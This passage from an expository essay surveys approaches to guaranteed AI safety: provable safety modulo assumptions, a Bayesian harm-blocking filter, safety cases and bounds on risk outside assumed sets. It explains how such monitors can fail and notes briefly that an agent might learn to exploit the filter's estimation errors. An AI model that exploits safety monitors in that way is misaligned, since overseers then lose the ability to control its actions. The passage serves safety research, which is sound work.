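Skeptics answer that these failures are numerous but not necessarily likely. A car that needs help on one trip in 100 tends to fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. According to the proponent, the engineers of such a car aren't yet dealing with the long tail.

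Both can be right about the same car at different times. Suppose the car has 100 common kinds of failure, each occurring on one trip in 10,000, and a million rare kinds, each occurring on one trip in a billion. Together they cause a failure on 1.1% of trips. The engineers fix each kind permanently after it first occurs.

After 100,000 trips, the engineers have fixed nearly all the common kinds of failure, and the failure rate is about 0.1%. After 100 million trips, they have also fixed about 95,000 rare kinds, but the rate is still about 0.09%.

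Whether this is good enough depends on how reliable the product must be. If one failure in 500 trips is acceptable, 100,000 test trips are plenty. If the limit is one in 100,000, the engineers need about 4.6 billion. The skeptics point out that large software companies release programs with many bugs and successfully fix them later. The proponent replies that those companies can do this because their bugs rarely kill anyone. In finance, one bug can ruin a company, as faulty software did to the American trading firm Knight Capital in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012.

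Corner cases are a reason to want guarantees, because a single guarantee can cover a huge number of them. A car that brakes for any obstacle doesn't have to classify the obstacle correctly. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever chain of errors leads it to try. The designer only has to make sure the permission system works, not list all those errors.

### Provable safety modulo assumptions

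In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the general case for quantitative guarantees, arguing that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

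Their proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of work among its research areas.

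Dalrymple and colleagues object that testing relies on strong assumptions, particularly that the test inputs resemble those in use. If people start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars, a safety record from earlier traffic may no longer apply. But a world model that leaves out this change has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include every future effect relevant to safety, which is extremely demanding. The bridge comparison is only partly reassuring, because measuring loads and testing materials is much easier than modeling everything an AI agent might affect.

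A debate about provably safe cars led to a helpful compromise. One critic argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a car may meet things its designers never imagined, such as new kinds of personal vehicle. A defender replied that the claim was only that the car would not cause an accident under stated conditions, and compared this to software provably free of certain technical flaws. Such software is worth having, even though a criminal might still trick an employee into handing over a password.

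The critic then proposed the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions explicitly and measure progress by how far they shrink them. The defender liked the idea and adopted the name. It is a good standard as long as nobody measures the assumptions by counting them, because a single assumption, such as "nobody will attack the system", can be much less plausible than a dozen assumptions about prices and permissions.

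In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether the system meets its safety requirements. They trace all the safety engineering failures behind such accidents to the validation of the requirements themselves, and often to earlier steps such as hazard analysis. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor.

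Bloomfield and Rushby therefore criticize the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues for covering only three of the eight steps and omitting the most failure-prone ones. The criticism is serious, but the same record also shows that verification is valuable. Accidents come from the requirements partly because the industry spends so much on making sure its systems meet them.

### Bounding harm without knowing the true model

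*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of theories instead of relying on a single world model. Each theory gives probabilities for what the system will observe and for whether an action will cause harm. Each also has a prior weight, its probability before any data. Its posterior weight, w, is proportional to the prior weight times the probability the theory gave to the data so far.

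Suppose one theory has 99.8% of the weight and predicts a 0.01% probability that a proposed action will cause harm, while another has 0.2% of the weight and predicts 10%. The weighted average is about 0.03%, so a filter that blocks actions with a predicted risk above 1% would allow this one, even though the risk is ten times the filter's limit if the second theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is cautious but still plausible. When the observations are independent draws from one distribution, they choose the theory c with the largest product w·h. In the example this is the second theory, because 0.2% × 10% is about twice 99.8% × 0.01%. The filter then blocks the action.

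The proof takes only a few steps. Write w* and h* for the true theory's weight and predicted risk. By the choice of c,

w_c·h_c ≥ w*·h*.

With enough independent data, the true theory gains the largest weight, so its weight w* is at least the cautious theory's weight w_c. The cautious theory's predicted risk h_c is therefore at least as high as the true risk h*. The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, and that the theories on the list are all different distributions. It doesn't give the amount of data needed, so an operator can't tell when the protection begins.

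An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never gain the largest weight, but its weight w* is still unlikely to fall very far below its prior weight p. Since 1/w* does not rise on average, Ville's inequality implies that w* stays above δ·p forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The same inequality limits the running products in Khosravi and Huo's system.

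For dependent data, the filter ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ·p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this group at every step, so the highest risk predicted by any theory in the group is an upper bound on the true risk.

The prior weight on the truth determines how cautious the filter has to be. With p = 1/1,000 and δ = 1%, α has to be below one in 100,000. If p is one in a billion, α has to be below one in 100 billion, and if p is zero, there is no guarantee. A smaller α keeps more theories in the group, so at least one is more likely to predict harm.

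Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The filter used 1,024 theories with equal prior weights. It rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At middling values, it did about as well as a filter that used the weighted average. The theorem provides a guarantee here only if α is below 1/1,024, where the filter is overcautious.

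Some theories also make identical predictions until it is too late. One might count harm when it happens and another only when the system records it. No data can distinguish these theories while the records are correct. If α is small enough, the filter keeps both. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

The method assumes that the list gives the truth a reasonable weight, rather than assuming something about the size of disturbances. This is a weaker assumption than that a single model is correct, but nobody can confirm it from the data. A working version would also have to estimate the weights with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might learn to exploit that network's errors.

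### How safety cases record assumptions

Engineers in other industries already document such assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

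Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for looking for doubts systematically. It splits each claim into smaller ones and adds a side-claim stating why the smaller ones are sufficient. Reviewers can attach a defeater, which is a specific reason for doubt, to any part of the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) keeps these defeaters and the team's responses in the safety case.

For the server agent with the prepaid account, the main claim could be that the account is never overdrawn. That claim would depend on the proof and on the claim that surcharges never exceed $2. A reviewer might add the defeater that the provider can change its prices without notice. The team would then have to change the system, openly accept the doubt as a residual risk, or refute the defeater, perhaps with a contract.

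Nuclear engineers use something very similar to a bounded uncertainty set. They choose "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning separately for events beyond the design basis, including ways to recover from them. They also warn that listing enough such events for AI may be difficult.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method for turning a list of doubts, called defeaters, into a measure of confidence, which is to count how many the team has resolved, such as eight out of ten. The count shows progress, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

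Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried using probabilities instead. When a claim needs every part of an argument to hold, the doubts about the parts add up, like the failure probabilities in a joint chance constraint. They applied this to a small, seven-component part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to have 95% confidence in the conclusion, which they consider very hard to achieve. A complete safety case would have many more components.

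Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for a different reason. They say these cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. They recommend a log of hazards and a named person who decides whether to accept each remaining risk. Maintaining the case is particularly important for conditional guarantees, because an assumption can be true at release and become false later, for example if a contract that caps the surcharge expires.

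### Adding the risk outside the set

Failures can happen inside the set or outside it, so

P(failure) ≤ P(failure inside U) + P(disturbance outside U).

If the proof is correct and the system matches the model, the first term is zero and the bound equals the second term. A more elaborate proof for the same set can't reduce it.

Doubt about the argument itself has a similar effect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. Then

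P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens in that case, P(X) is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and concludes that the upper limit on its risk mostly reflects the chance of a flawed safety assessment.

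Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation from errors in the model and errors in the underlying theory. Proof-checking software can nearly eliminate calculation errors, but not the other two kinds.

The monitor from the worked example has the same problem. With a margin of 13.8, it misses one dangerous action in a million under the light law and about 2,020 in a million under the heavy law. If the designer is 99% sure of the light law and thinks the heavy law is the only alternative, the overall probability of a miss is about 21 in a million, and about 20 of that 21 comes from the 1% chance that the heavy law is correct.

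Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive a worst case for such doubts. If an expert believes with confidence 1 − x that a system's failure rate is at most y, the probability that it fails on the next use is at most

x + y − xy.

In the worst case, the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. To support a limit of one in 1,000, the expert would therefore need to be 99.91% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000.

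Use without failure can quickly reduce the doubt. An expert who is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 0.05% can initially claim only an upper limit of about 1.05%. After 50 uses without a failure, that limit falls to 0.057%, because a system that always fails would have failed by then. But Bishop and colleagues assume that the uses are representative, which rules out an attacker who has yet to try, and that someone would notice every failure.

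The chance of failure also depends on whether doubt about the assumption applies to each case separately or to the whole deployment. If each case independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disturbance outside the set, at least one of 10,000 cases will almost certainly have one. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assumption is false throughout the deployment, and it otherwise always holds, the chance of any failure is at most 0.1%.

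When several assumptions could fail, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends adding their probabilities of failure unless there is evidence about how the failures overlap. Multiplying the failure rates of backup safeguards gives a smaller number, but it requires the failures to be independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an example in which at least two of three AI agents have to succeed. The failure rate is 33.8% if their errors are independent and about 37% under one model consistent with the measured correlation. It also warns that more data doesn't fix a certificate based on the wrong model of dependence.

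If the size of the damage matters, the designer can multiply the second term by the largest possible loss. When one disturbance in 10,000 falls outside the set and the account declines anything above $5,000, failures outside the set cost at most 50 cents per action on average. Lowering that limit to $50 makes the bound 100 times smaller. Under a power law with γ = 2, the designer would have to make the set ten times as wide to get the same reduction. If losses have no cap, this method gives no bound.
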